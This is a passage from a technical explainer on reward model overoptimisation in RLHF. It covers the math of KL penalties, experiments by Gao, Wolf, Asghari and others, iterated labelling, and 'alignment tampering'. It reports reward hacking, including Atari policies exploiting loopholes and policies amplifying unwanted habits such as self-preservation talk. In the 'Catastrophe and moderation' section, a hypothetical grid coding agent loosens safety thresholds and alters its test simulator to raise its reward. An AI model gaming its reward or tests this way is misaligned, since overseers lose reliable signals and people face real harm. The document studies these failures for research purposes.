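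Independent errors can't push the true reward below its starting point, though, because a better answer always needs a smaller upward error to reach a given score. The true reward can fall below that point only if large errors are more common among bad answers. A shortcut can cause this. If a reward model scores confident prose too highly, its largest errors may fall on answers that are confident and wrong.

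Errors can cause trouble even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on middling answers, with true rewards between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. Only one answer in a billion has a true reward of 6. A middling answer can score 6 with an error of about three standard deviations, and errors that large are far more common. Almost all the top scores therefore go to middling answers. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of the selected answers tends to 0, but by their own formula it tends to 1, because middling answers near the upper end need the smallest errors. Their conclusion still holds, since the true reward stops rising either way.

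The true reward can also fall because optimisation produces answers unlike the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of the length shortcut, which can work well on ordinary answers but fail on the very long ones a policy writes once it has learned to increase length. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

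### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers often restrain the policy by subtracting a penalty from the score, equal to β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, the policy then maximises

Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the reference policy and the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the KL divergence. It averages, over the policy's answers, the log of how many times more probable each has become. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's answers (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. With natural logs, the unit is the nat.

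To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer a to answer b. The average score changes in proportion to s(b) − s(a), and the penalty changes in proportion to β[log(π(b)/π₀(b)) − log(π(a)/π₀(a))]. At the optimum no such move helps, so these two quantities must be equal for every pair of answers. It follows that s(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same number for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

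π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The four-answer example, in which one step multiplied each probability by e^A, happened to land exactly on this optimum for β = 1.

With the score split into true reward and error as before, s = r + e, the odds of answer b against answer a become

(reference odds) × exp((r(b) − r(a))/β) × exp((e(b) − e(a))/β).

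A score error therefore multiplies an answer's odds by exp(error/β) relative to an answer with no error. An error of 1.2 points, as in the four-answer example, multiplies the odds by 3.3 at β = 1, by 11 at β = 0.5 and by about 160,000 at β = 0.1. Lowering β magnifies differences in true reward in the same way, so the outcome depends on which answers have the errors.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) splits the score into a true part and a spurious part, and groups the answers by true quality. The spurious part multiplies each group's weight by the average of exp(spurious part/β) within that group. If this average is the same for every group, it cancels, and the policy's answers have the same distribution of true quality as they would without the spurious part.

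Independent errors therefore increase the policy's KL divergence at a given β without reducing its true reward. With the two bell curves from the start, the best policy has an average true reward of 1/β, as it would with a perfect reward model, but its KL divergence is 1/β² instead of 1/(2β²). If the KL divergence is limited to K nats, the average true reward reaches √K, compared with √(2K) for a perfect reward model.

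If the errors vary more among bad answers than among good ones, the cancellation fails, even when the errors average zero in both groups. Suppose half of the bad answers have an error of +2 and half have −2, while the reward model scores good answers exactly. At β = 0.5, the average of exp(e/β) is about 27 for the bad answers and 1 for the good ones, so the errors multiply the ratio of bad answers to good ones by about 27. The largest errors dominate an average of exponentials, so a group's average error is a poor guide to how common its answers become.

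### One answer in a thousand

A reward model can look nearly perfect on the reference policy's answers and still ruin a policy optimised against it. Suppose 99.9% of reference answers have a score and a true reward of 0, and the other 0.1% have a score of 5 but a true reward of −5. The error on that 0.1% is 10 points, but the average absolute error over all answers is only 0.01. A test of 1,000 random answers would include none of the misjudged ones 37% of the time.

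At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the weight of the bad answers by e⁵, or about 148, so they make up 0.148 / (0.999 + 0.148), or about 13%, of its answers. At β = 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they make up about 96%. The average score is then 4.8, up from almost 0 before optimisation, while the average true reward has fallen to −4.8.

In this example the policy has nothing to gain, so the true reward falls from the start. Suppose instead that 10% of the reference answers are good, with a score and a true reward of 2, and 89.9% have 0 for both:

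| Penalty | Good answers | Bad answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 23% | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| β = 1.5 | 29% | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| β = 1 | 41% | 8.3% | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.5 | 19% | 78% | 4.26 | −3.50 |

At first the good answers' share increases the most, because there are a hundred times as many of them as bad answers. But the bad answers score higher, so their share grows proportionally faster and eventually overtakes that of the good answers. As β falls from 2 to 1, the score more than doubles but the true reward ends where it started, so anyone watching only the score would keep optimising. Best-of-n has the same weakness, because it selects a bad answer whenever the sample contains one. This happens 1.6% of the time with a sample of 16 and 63% of the time with a sample of 1,000.

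The damage is limited here because no error exceeds 10. It has no such limit when the errors are heavy-tailed. The average of exp(e/β) is then infinite for every β, so the formula no longer gives a best policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward is hardly better than the reference policy's.

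Their proof builds such a policy by making answers with errors above a threshold t appear about 1/t of the time. This raises the average score by about a point or more, whatever the threshold. The table compares what it costs in KL divergence if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and if it is e^(−t), which is not:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL with a heavy tail | KL with an exponential tail |
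|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its score with almost no penalty by very rarely writing a terrible answer that the reward model scores highly enough. With the exponential tail, answers above the threshold are so improbable that the penalty doesn't shrink. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed and independent and the true reward has no upper limit.

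The theorem on heavy tails shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow during training, in which case the policy could still really improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the policy reaches that target, it can raise its score by making rare errors more extreme, and it may lower the quality of its ordinary outputs to keep the KL divergence at the target.

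### The experiment of 2022

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting in *Over Optimization*, another chapter of his textbook. Unlike an overfitted model, an overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as on those it was trained on, but the score no longer tracks what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this using the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold reward. They left out the usual KL penalty in most PPO runs.

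The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, while the small reward models' scores continued to climb. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, as the distance from the initial policy. The KL divergence for best-of-n follows from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. They fitted a simple formula for each method, with two constants, a and b, that differ between methods and reward models. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas:

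| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a / (2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly it erodes. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about seven times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second formula can't be right near the starting point, where it makes the slope infinite.

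They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for samples of up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula, although both formulas came from trial and error rather than theory.

Larger reward models had higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every size, and only *b* fell as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore delayed the decline without making the early gains much faster.

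More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

The gap between score and gold reward was nearly the same for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

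Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar result. KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, because a policy can change in many ways that increase it without affecting the score or the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

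Because the gold reward model supplies the labels, the set-up leaves out the mistakes of human labellers, who can contradict themselves, get tired or fall for a persuasive answer. The curves therefore show only how the small reward models' errors affect the policy. Gao and colleagues point out that human mistakes would add to the decline. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other in ways that make the results a poor guide to training on human labels.

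Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a dataset of human preferences in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model. Both models' scores for the policy's answers rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The second model can reveal errors peculiar to the first, but not errors that both learned from the same kind of labels. The true reward may therefore have stopped rising earlier than this test suggests.

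### Which kind of error caused the decline

If the errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, the gold reward would have kept rising forever, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have caused the fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike the training data. They interpret b as a measure of that effect, and a as reflecting the share of the gain lost to noise. These interpretations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

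Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

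Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored only a few points above ordinary text and was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average score would be less than 0.03 points higher. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same KL divergence.

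This suggests that heavy tails were not the cause. Kwa and colleagues propose that the errors depend on the true reward, so that features that lead to large errors also make answers worse. They acknowledge other explanations, such as that a stronger search might find extreme scores in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested. They also measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, because they had no true reward to compare the scores with.

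### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M).

The derivation uses a simple model. Every possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and for each prompt a randomly chosen fraction p of the answers is relevant. The reference policy chooses among the relevant answers without information about their rewards. Two separate arguments then establish limits on the gain.

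If a quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) to raise its average by g. A KL divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). In the earlier example σ was 1, so this limit equals the √(2K) that a perfect reward model achieved.

The labels set the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Since rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other answer. The policy can therefore at best pick the highest of about 2pM draws from a bell curve, which exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

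To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which is enough to rank them, or nearly enough if the labels are noisy. A policy that picks the highest-ranked relevant answer comes within a constant factor of the limit. The labels now cover about √(2M) answers instead of 2M, but this makes little difference because log √M is half of log M.

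If this law holds, extra labels have sharply diminishing returns. Once labels are the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires four times the log M, so a developer with 600 comparisons would need 600⁴, or about 130 billion. The law also implies that developers should let K grow with log M, because a smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused and a larger one brings no further gain. Since the fraction p is unknown in practice, the law gives only the rate at which K should grow, not a specific KL divergence to use.

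In the construction, the score is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the labels, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. The gain levels off once K exceeds log M. The derivation therefore does not explain why the true reward falls. A decline requires a reward model that uses its labels imperfectly, as real ones do.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers split each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs. They varied the training set by adding prompts, from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They repeated the analysis by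 reweighting the same answers in proportion to exp(score/β), the optimum under a KL penalty.

For each setting, they trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M). The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for some of the settings:

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
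| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and a third of them differed from the exact ones. In every setting, the results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When matched at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With the smallest reward model and noisy labels, log M fits slightly better. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models with exact labels, but not for the smallest.

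The experiment also differs from ordinary RLHF. It used a model to supply the gold reward and trained no policy with reinforcement learning, since both methods only chose among answers the original policy had already written. A trained policy could produce answers that almost never appear in such a sample, and Gao and colleagues expect the worst errors on those answers. Finding the best n also required the gold reward, so the measured peaks show what developers could achieve if they knew exactly when to stop.

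### Catastrophe and moderation

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the decline could become catastrophic with more capable systems. They consider an agent that acts in the world and whose reward depends only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds at which equipment shuts down to protect itself, and pass the tests by altering the simulator. Both changes would raise the reward while making a major blackout more likely.

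They compare two robots, neither of which has any information about what people want. An untrained robot that acts at random will probably fall over and do no further harm. A supremely capable robot that maximises a random reward may rearrange its surroundings in ways that hardly anyone would want. Optimising an uninformative reward is therefore worse than not optimising at all, because the harm comes from the robot's competence. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

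The paper's main theorem gives the minimum information a reward function must contain about people's true preferences to avoid this. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome is reachable with probability p, the agent has to go about 1/p places down its ranking to find one it can reach, so the outcomes in all of those places must be acceptable. The minimum number of bits is therefore 1/p times a factor that depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are.

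Both quantities are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the term for optimising a random reward is 0.01, and p is one in a million. The theorem then requires about 2.3 million bits. A comparison label contains at most one bit, so this would take at least 36 times as many labels as the summarisation project collected, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be far larger, because specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes and a safe reward function might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

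The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one doesn't help predict another. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. In a second version of the theorem, outcomes fall into groups whose members all have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, so a whole group can be as hard to reach as a single outcome. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

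They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which favours moderate optimisation. However little information the designer can convey, some combination of reward function and KL penalty strength does better than acting without information, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good. This fits the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the gold reward rose before it fell, and by Bai and colleagues, where the policy's scores from both reward models rose for much of its training.

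The law doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be, and in practice developers can't see the peak, because the score keeps rising as they pass it. Marklund and colleagues' warning applies to a reward function that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that an agent could avoid some of the danger by continuing to learn what people want while it acts, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

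## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

The most direct way to keep learning what people want is to ask them about the answers the policy writes now. Researchers call this iterated or online RLHF. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy trains on the current reward model's scores.
2. It writes new answers to a set of prompts.
3. People compare the new answers.
4. Developers retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
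5. The next round starts with the retrained reward model.

An error in an answer's score doesn't affect the reward model's loss until a person has compared that answer with another. The loss then includes the difference between the person's choice and the preference the scores predict, and retraining changes the scores to reduce that difference.

In the earlier example, one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers was bad, with a score of 5 and a true reward of −5, and the other answers had 0 for both. A thousand random pairs from the reference policy contain about two bad answers. The policy optimised at β = 0.5 produces bad answers 96% of the time, so a thousand of its pairs contain about 1,900. When a labeller picks an ordinary answer over a bad one, the residual is 0.993, close to the maximum of 1.

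Many of those 1,900 answers are wasted, though. A comparison of two bad answers contains no evidence that both have too high a score, so only pairs with exactly one bad answer expose the error:

| Source of the 1,000 pairs | Bad answers | Pairs with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers from the reference policy | 2 | 2 |
| Both from the policy at β = 1 | 260 | 225 |
| Both from the policy at β = 0.5 | 1,910 | 83 |
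| One from the reference policy, one from the policy at β = 0.5 | 960 | 956 |

It therefore helps to collect labels before the policy has fully exploited an error, or to pair the policy's new answers with older ones, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their summaries.

One round of new labels may not be enough, because the policy exploits the largest errors first. Suppose another 0.1% of reference answers score 3 but have a true reward of −5. At β = 0.5, they make up only 1.7% of the policy's answers, because most of its answers are ones that score 5. If the new labels correct only the answers that score 5, those that score 3 will make up 29% of the next policy's answers.

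### Early experiments with games and simulated robots

In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the policy kept acting while contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and the reward model kept training on all the comparisons so far. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. Labels on less than 1% of the interactions were enough for the simulated robots to do nearly as well as with the true reward.

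To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, the researchers gathered all of them at the start of training instead. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policies did poorly. Human mistakes can't explain this result, because a program supplied the labels from the true reward. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. This is probably because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained few examples of winning.

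*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine games. The policy first imitated an expert player, then went through 500 rounds of training with up to 6,800 labels. In most runs, a program again labelled the clips according to the game's points.

The researchers compared the reward model's scores with the points over stretches of about two seconds and about a minute. When the labels came from the program, the scores generally matched the points well, especially over the longer stretches. The sizes of rewards were harder to learn because the comparison labels didn't record them.

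They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than the original, which had trained while the reward model was still being updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the game score collapsed. The labels came from the original policy's behavior during training, and the new policy probably reached situations they didn't cover.

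Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind while new labels were still being collected. When a policy exploits a loophole, the behavior soon appears throughout the clips, and those clips are marked as worse in the next round of labels. They concluded that continued feedback was effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

Human labels worked about as well as the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The labellers made mistakes on 5–10% of comparisons, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that they rewarded something other than points. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball, so the policy could gain reward by dropping it if the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the policy became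 passive. Each setting had only one run with human labels, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Repeated rounds with language models

These game-playing networks were small, and anyone could see a loophole in a short clip. Language model answers take longer to judge, and their faults are easier to miss, but developers have still used the loop for years. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic adopted it in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Meta's Llama series among the systems trained this way. People supplied over a million annotations for Llama 2's chat models, according to *IterAlign* (2024), and *Llama 2* (2023) describes the annotators' work as key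 to the tuned models' performance.

None of this isolates the effect of new labels, because developers change other things between rounds. Wolf and colleagues therefore simulated four rounds under controlled conditions. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in place of people. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could change a lot.

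In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar divergences. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed with each round. For most methods, though, the gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds gave the best results. But by the fourth round it had four times as many labels, and more labels help even if they all come from the reference policy. The variant trained only on the latest round's labels is a fairer test of new labels, and it still avoided the collapse with no more labels than in the first round.

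New labels corrected the reward model only near the answers that had been labelled. In every round, the distribution of its scores first matched that of the gold reward, then drifted away as the policy moved beyond those answers.

A better reward model also didn't necessarily repair a policy that had already gone wrong. The most reliable approach was to restart from the reference policy in each round. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward was zero or lower in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. Even an accurate reward model produces only small updates when the answers are so similar.

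Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested larger models at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated human choices. They compared four methods:

| Method | Who writes the answers for labelling |
|---|---|
| Offline | The reference policy |
| Periodic | A new policy after every 25,600 labels |
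| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The same as online, with pairs chosen where the reward model is uncertain |

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The comparison between offline and periodic training is the most informative, because both fit a reward model and then optimise the policy from the same starting points. The main difference between them is which policy wrote the labelled answers.

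The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Fresh labels account for only part of that tenfold gain, because the online methods also updated the policy differently. For example, they trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers and added a small positive constant to each advantage. Without that constant, performance eventually collapsed.

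Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold gain, with a million labels matching a billion offline ones. To get this figure, they extend the offline curve to a billion labels, about 5,000 times the number of prompts they had for training, using a formula in which every method's win rate approaches 100%. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the results, so a mistake in its preferences wouldn't show up in them.

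Repeated rounds can help even without new human labels. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) describes three rounds in which a reward model scored the policy's new answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose by 13.74, 3.22 and 3.44 percentage points, ending at 37.51%, compared with 35.93% for a single round on all the data. The answers also became significantly longer. No person judged the new answers, so the gain in win rate can't come from correcting the reward model.

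The size of the benefit also depends on whether the baseline uses a reward model. Many offline baselines use DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the gap between offline and iterative training to the reward model itself, based on controlled experiments. Asghari and colleagues likewise found that their online methods without a reward model could not compete with the one that had it.

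### Choosing which answers to label

People can judge only a small share of the policy's outputs, so researchers have tried to pick the most informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent labellers the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that the method did not improve results and slowed training, so they chose clips at random.

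Asghari and colleagues had more success with a version that needed less computation. They attached 100 small networks to one large reward model, and each predicted the labeller's choice slightly differently. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm selected the pair on which the predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The most informative pair of answers was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

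Like Bai and colleagues' comparison of two reward models, choosing pairs by disagreement misses any shortcut that all the networks have learned.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look instead for conflicts between the reward model and the policy. For each answer to a prompt, they calculate

| (s(y) − average s) / (standard deviation of s) − (log π₀(y) − average log π₀) / (standard deviation of log π₀) |,

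where the outer bars mean absolute value and the averages run over several answers to the same prompt. If an answer's score is two standard deviations above average and its log probability is one below, the conflict is 3. The method collects labels for prompts where the average conflict is high and the two rankings disagree. The idea is that a capable policy's probabilities carry some information about quality, so a strong conflict suggests that the policy or the reward model is wrong.

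They tested one round of this with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model that had seen only part of the data. A larger reward model supplied the new labels and the gold reward. These are the results at their best settings:

| New labels | Gold reward for helpfulness (higher is better) | Gold reward for safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.32 | 3.92 |
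| Random answers | 1.03 | −0.64 |
| The same number of high-conflict answers | 3.36 | −2.90 |

Liu and colleagues also found that stricter thresholds gave better results with fewer labels, which they take as evidence that the method finds the answers that matter. But results also improved with the random sets, which shrank to match. On helpfulness, the gold reward for random sets rose from 0.22 with the largest set to 1.03 with the smallest. The choice of answers can't explain that improvement, so something else in the set-up must have affected the results. The method's advantage over random selection at each size is stronger evidence that it finds the answers that matter.

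All these methods choose among answers that the policy has already written. In the example with one bad answer in a thousand, 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would include about 16 bad ones. Perfect selection could therefore raise the number of useful pairs from two to 16, but an optimised policy would supply far more.

### Delays, costs and shared errors

In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, labels from a program arrived after every round, while human labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The policy took about 1.2 million steps between batches of human labels, and this delay may account for part of the difference between human and program labels. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 choices, which a simulator can supply at once. With human labellers, the policy would have to wait for each batch or continue training on outdated scores.

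Labels also take longer to collect for language models. 1,000 comparisons of game clips take about an hour at three to five seconds each. Wen, Zhong and colleagues allowed their judges three to ten minutes per answer, and at that rate checking both answers in 1,000 pairs would take 100 to 330 hours.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes correcting the reward model for the policy's shift without new answers or labels, which avoids the wait for them. This could make better use of the labels developers already have. But if only two of those labels are for answers the policy now writes, no correction can supply the missing human judgements.

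New labels also do not correct an error that the raters share. If three of four people preferred the bad answers in the example to ordinary ones, retraining would lower the bad answers' score only from 5 to 1.10, which is still 6.1 points above their true reward. In Pong and Breakout, too, retraining on new labels could not correct the labellers' preference for hitting the ball.

### Policies whose answers bias the labels

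The loop also lets the policy influence its own training data, because labellers can choose only between answers it generates. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen a behaviour that no labeller wants.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond in one of two ways to prompts containing the words "can you". About half the time it wrote a good answer that mentioned AI, whether or not AI was relevant, and the rest of the time it wrote a poor answer that didn't. They then ran ordinary RLHF on this policy. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

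Given two similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79.4% of the time. But the policy's good answers usually did mention it. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the winner mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the loser did. When people labelled pairs in a survey, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. The reward model wrongly learned from these labels to favour mentions of AI. On new pairs of similar answers, it gave the one that mentioned AI a higher score 76.9% of the time.

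Before optimisation, 19% of the policy's answers to the test prompts mentioned AI. After training with PPO or DPO, nearly all did. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues repeated this best-of-n experiment with nine other habits, including making sexist claims, promoting brands such as Nike, and talking about self-preservation. All nine became more common.

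The reward model caused only part of the increase. Four public reward models also made the word more frequent in best-of-n sampling, even though they preferred answers without it when the answers were otherwise similar. They correctly chose the better answers, and the policy rarely wrote a good answer without the word. To isolate the reward model's contribution, the researchers used the biased labels to train two ordinary models that didn't already overuse the word. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, far less than in the original policy.

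They then tried the relabelling loop. In each new round, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and the researchers added the new labels to the old ones and restarted training from the initial policy. The habit grew as fast as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth, but by then answer quality was also improving more slowly.

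The loop was slow because the optimised policy mentioned AI in almost every answer. Both answers in a new pair usually had the word, so the labels gave no evidence about it and diluted the old bias without contradicting it. Pairs of similar answers, one with the word and one without, would have given that evidence, since GPT-4.1 usually preferred the version without it. The policy was unlikely to write such pairs itself, so developers would have had to construct them, which would have required knowing which habit to look for.

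Hahm and colleagues propose looking for unknown habits by checking whether a policy's answers to a prompt fall into two separate clusters, one with higher scores than the other. The most common word pair in the prompts this method flagged was "can you". By their measure, 56% of the flags were false alarms, which is too many for practical use.

Despite its name, "tampering" requires no intent, and the policy does not need to be aware that it is in training. The researchers deliberately created the link between answer quality and the habit, and they leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. A weak link is enough. When answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when the two kinds of answer were equally good.

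## Discounting, limiting or replacing the score

Some remedies need no new human labels for most of the policy's answers. Developers can limit how far training moves the policy, lower the scores they trust least, change what the reward model learns from its existing labels, or take the reward from another source.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model's errors grow as the answers become less familiar. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a general inequality to explain why this helps. If K is the KL divergence and e is the score error, the average size of the error over the policy's answers is at most

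(K + log(average of exp(λ|e|))) / λ,

where the average inside the logarithm runs over the reference policy's answers and λ can be any positive number. If large errors are rare enough among the reference policy's answers, a policy with a small K can't have a large average error.

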